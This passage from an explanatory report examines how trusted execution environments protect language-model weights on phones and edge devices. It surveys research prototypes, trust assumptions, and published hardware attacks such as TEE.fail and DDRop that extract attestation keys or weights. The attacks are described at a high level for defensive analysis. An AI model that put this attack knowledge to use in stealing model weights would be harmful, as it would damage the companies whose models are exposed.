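These are research prototypes, and bringing them to phones would take work on each chip. Moon and colleagues found that on the Pixel 6, only the separate secure operating system can reset the accelerator, so the hypervisor would have to go through that system. FlexServe's developers could not adapt the NPU maker's closed software, so they relied on a community project that had worked out how the NPU operates.

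### Confidential GPUs outside data centres

All three systems rely on an accelerator built into the main chip. An edge computer with a separate graphics card would need a confidential GPU, which protects its own memory and can prove that it is genuine. These GPUs are still found mostly in servers. Wang and colleagues wrote that phones did not yet have the hardware for confidential virtual machines, which server systems use to protect language models.

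Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), designed as a successor to TrustZone's form of isolation, also encrypts protected memory. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) had to test it in simulation, and Moon and colleagues reported the same year that no hardware with CCA was available. According to the survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), CCA's built-in protection covers the main processor but not the memory of a separate graphics card. Research prototypes have extended it to accelerators.

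An NPU could also protect its own memory by encrypting it. Peng, Yang and colleagues designed such an NPU in *SecNPU* (2025) and estimated that it would need 1.63% more chip area and 6.6% more power. These increases are modest, but the results come from a simulator.

### What the company has to trust

A company that relies on any of these systems has to trust the chip maker, because the hardware must enforce the memory limits and hold the device's secret keys. The company must also trust the firmware, the built-in software that checks each program as the device starts and controls the highest privileges afterwards.

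The isolation software is a further risk. ASGARD's hypervisor has only about 14,000 lines of code, but on current chips of this type, privileged software in TrustZone can read all ordinary memory, including the protected virtual machine. A flaw in the phone maker's secure operating system could therefore expose even a model that runs outside TrustZone.

TZ-LLM runs the open-source inference engine llama.cpp inside the TEE. An error in how llama.cpp handles a prompt could leak weights even if the chip worked perfectly. FlexServe's protected program needs the device maker's signature, so an app company could not install it without the maker's cooperation.

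None of the three systems defends against physical attacks or side channels. TZ-LLM exposes the sizes of the weight matrices and the duration of each NPU job to the ordinary system. Wang and colleagues expect this to reveal the model's structure but not its weights. They knew of no public report of a side-channel attack stealing the weights of an on-device language model.

### Attacks on server processors

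Intel's and AMD's server TEEs encrypt memory, so someone who taps the connection to the memory chips should see only scrambled data. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys using a device placed on this connection. The device's parts cost less than $1,000, and the attack worked even on fully updated machines (The Hacker News, 2025).

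The news site SC Media attributes the weakness to deterministic encryption, which always turns the same data at the same location into the same scrambled data. Two slightly earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on older DDR4 memory, according to SecurityWeek, while TEE.fail works on DDR5.

Some of the stolen keys were attestation keys, which let an attacker make an unprotected machine pass as a genuine TEE. A company that trusted the attestation would send its model to that machine. The researchers showed that this also undermines Nvidia's confidential GPUs, whose attestation depends on the server's main processor.

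The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes another attack, from September, in which an attacker who controls the server makes the processor accept out-of-date encrypted data. A timeline on the website Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing patterns in encrypted data.

AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation for TEE.fail because its technology does not cover physical attacks. Intel did not plan one either, according to SC Media. That position is easier to defend for a guarded data centre than for a customer's device, where the person with physical access is the one the weights must be protected from.

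### Attacks on phone chips

TEE.fail and DDRop target servers, and neither shows that a phone's TEE is broken. A phone's memory is harder to tap because it usually sits on or beside the processor, without the sockets that hold a server's memory modules. But an attacker who did tap it could read the weights directly, because TrustZone does not encrypt memory.

Phone chips also have flaws. In June 2026, the research group Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, an attack on the start-up code of some iPhone chips, according to TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years* (2026). The manufacturer writes this code permanently into the chip, so a software update cannot repair it. A TEE depends on the start-up code to load only genuine software, though the attack does not by itself show that anyone can read the protected area's memory.

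Osservatorio Nessuno's *Demystifying phone unlocking tools* (2026) explains that companies selling phone-unlocking tools exploit the same kinds of flaws that researchers publish. A competitor who wants a valuable model may therefore not need to find a flaw without help.

### What each kind of failure exposes

In all of these designs, breaking the TEE exposes every weight, because the TEE holds the whole model, the keys that undo the obfuscation, or the layers that a partly shielded model keeps hidden.

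Obfuscation can also fail even if the TEE remains secure, as ArrowRevelio showed. Suppose that over a product's lifetime there is a 5% chance that someone breaks the TEE and, independently, a 20% chance that someone breaks the obfuscation. The chance of losing the weights is then 5% with the whole model inside the TEE and 1 − 0.95 × 0.80 = 24% with obfuscation.

These percentages are invented, and the chance of a broken TEE may differ between the two designs. Running the whole model inside the TEE requires more protected code and gives the TEE control of the accelerator, which leaves more room for error. In this example, though, the chance of a broken TEE would have to rise from 5% to more than 24% before obfuscation was safer.

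A device maker can also fix many TEE flaws with an update, which protects devices that nobody has attacked yet. Obfuscated weights are harder to protect after a failure, because the device's owner already has them and obfuscating them again does not protect copies that an attacker saved earlier.

With either design, a thief needs only one vulnerable phone among those the company allows to run the model. The company can use attestation to refuse phones with known flaws, as long as nobody has stolen the keys that attestation relies on.
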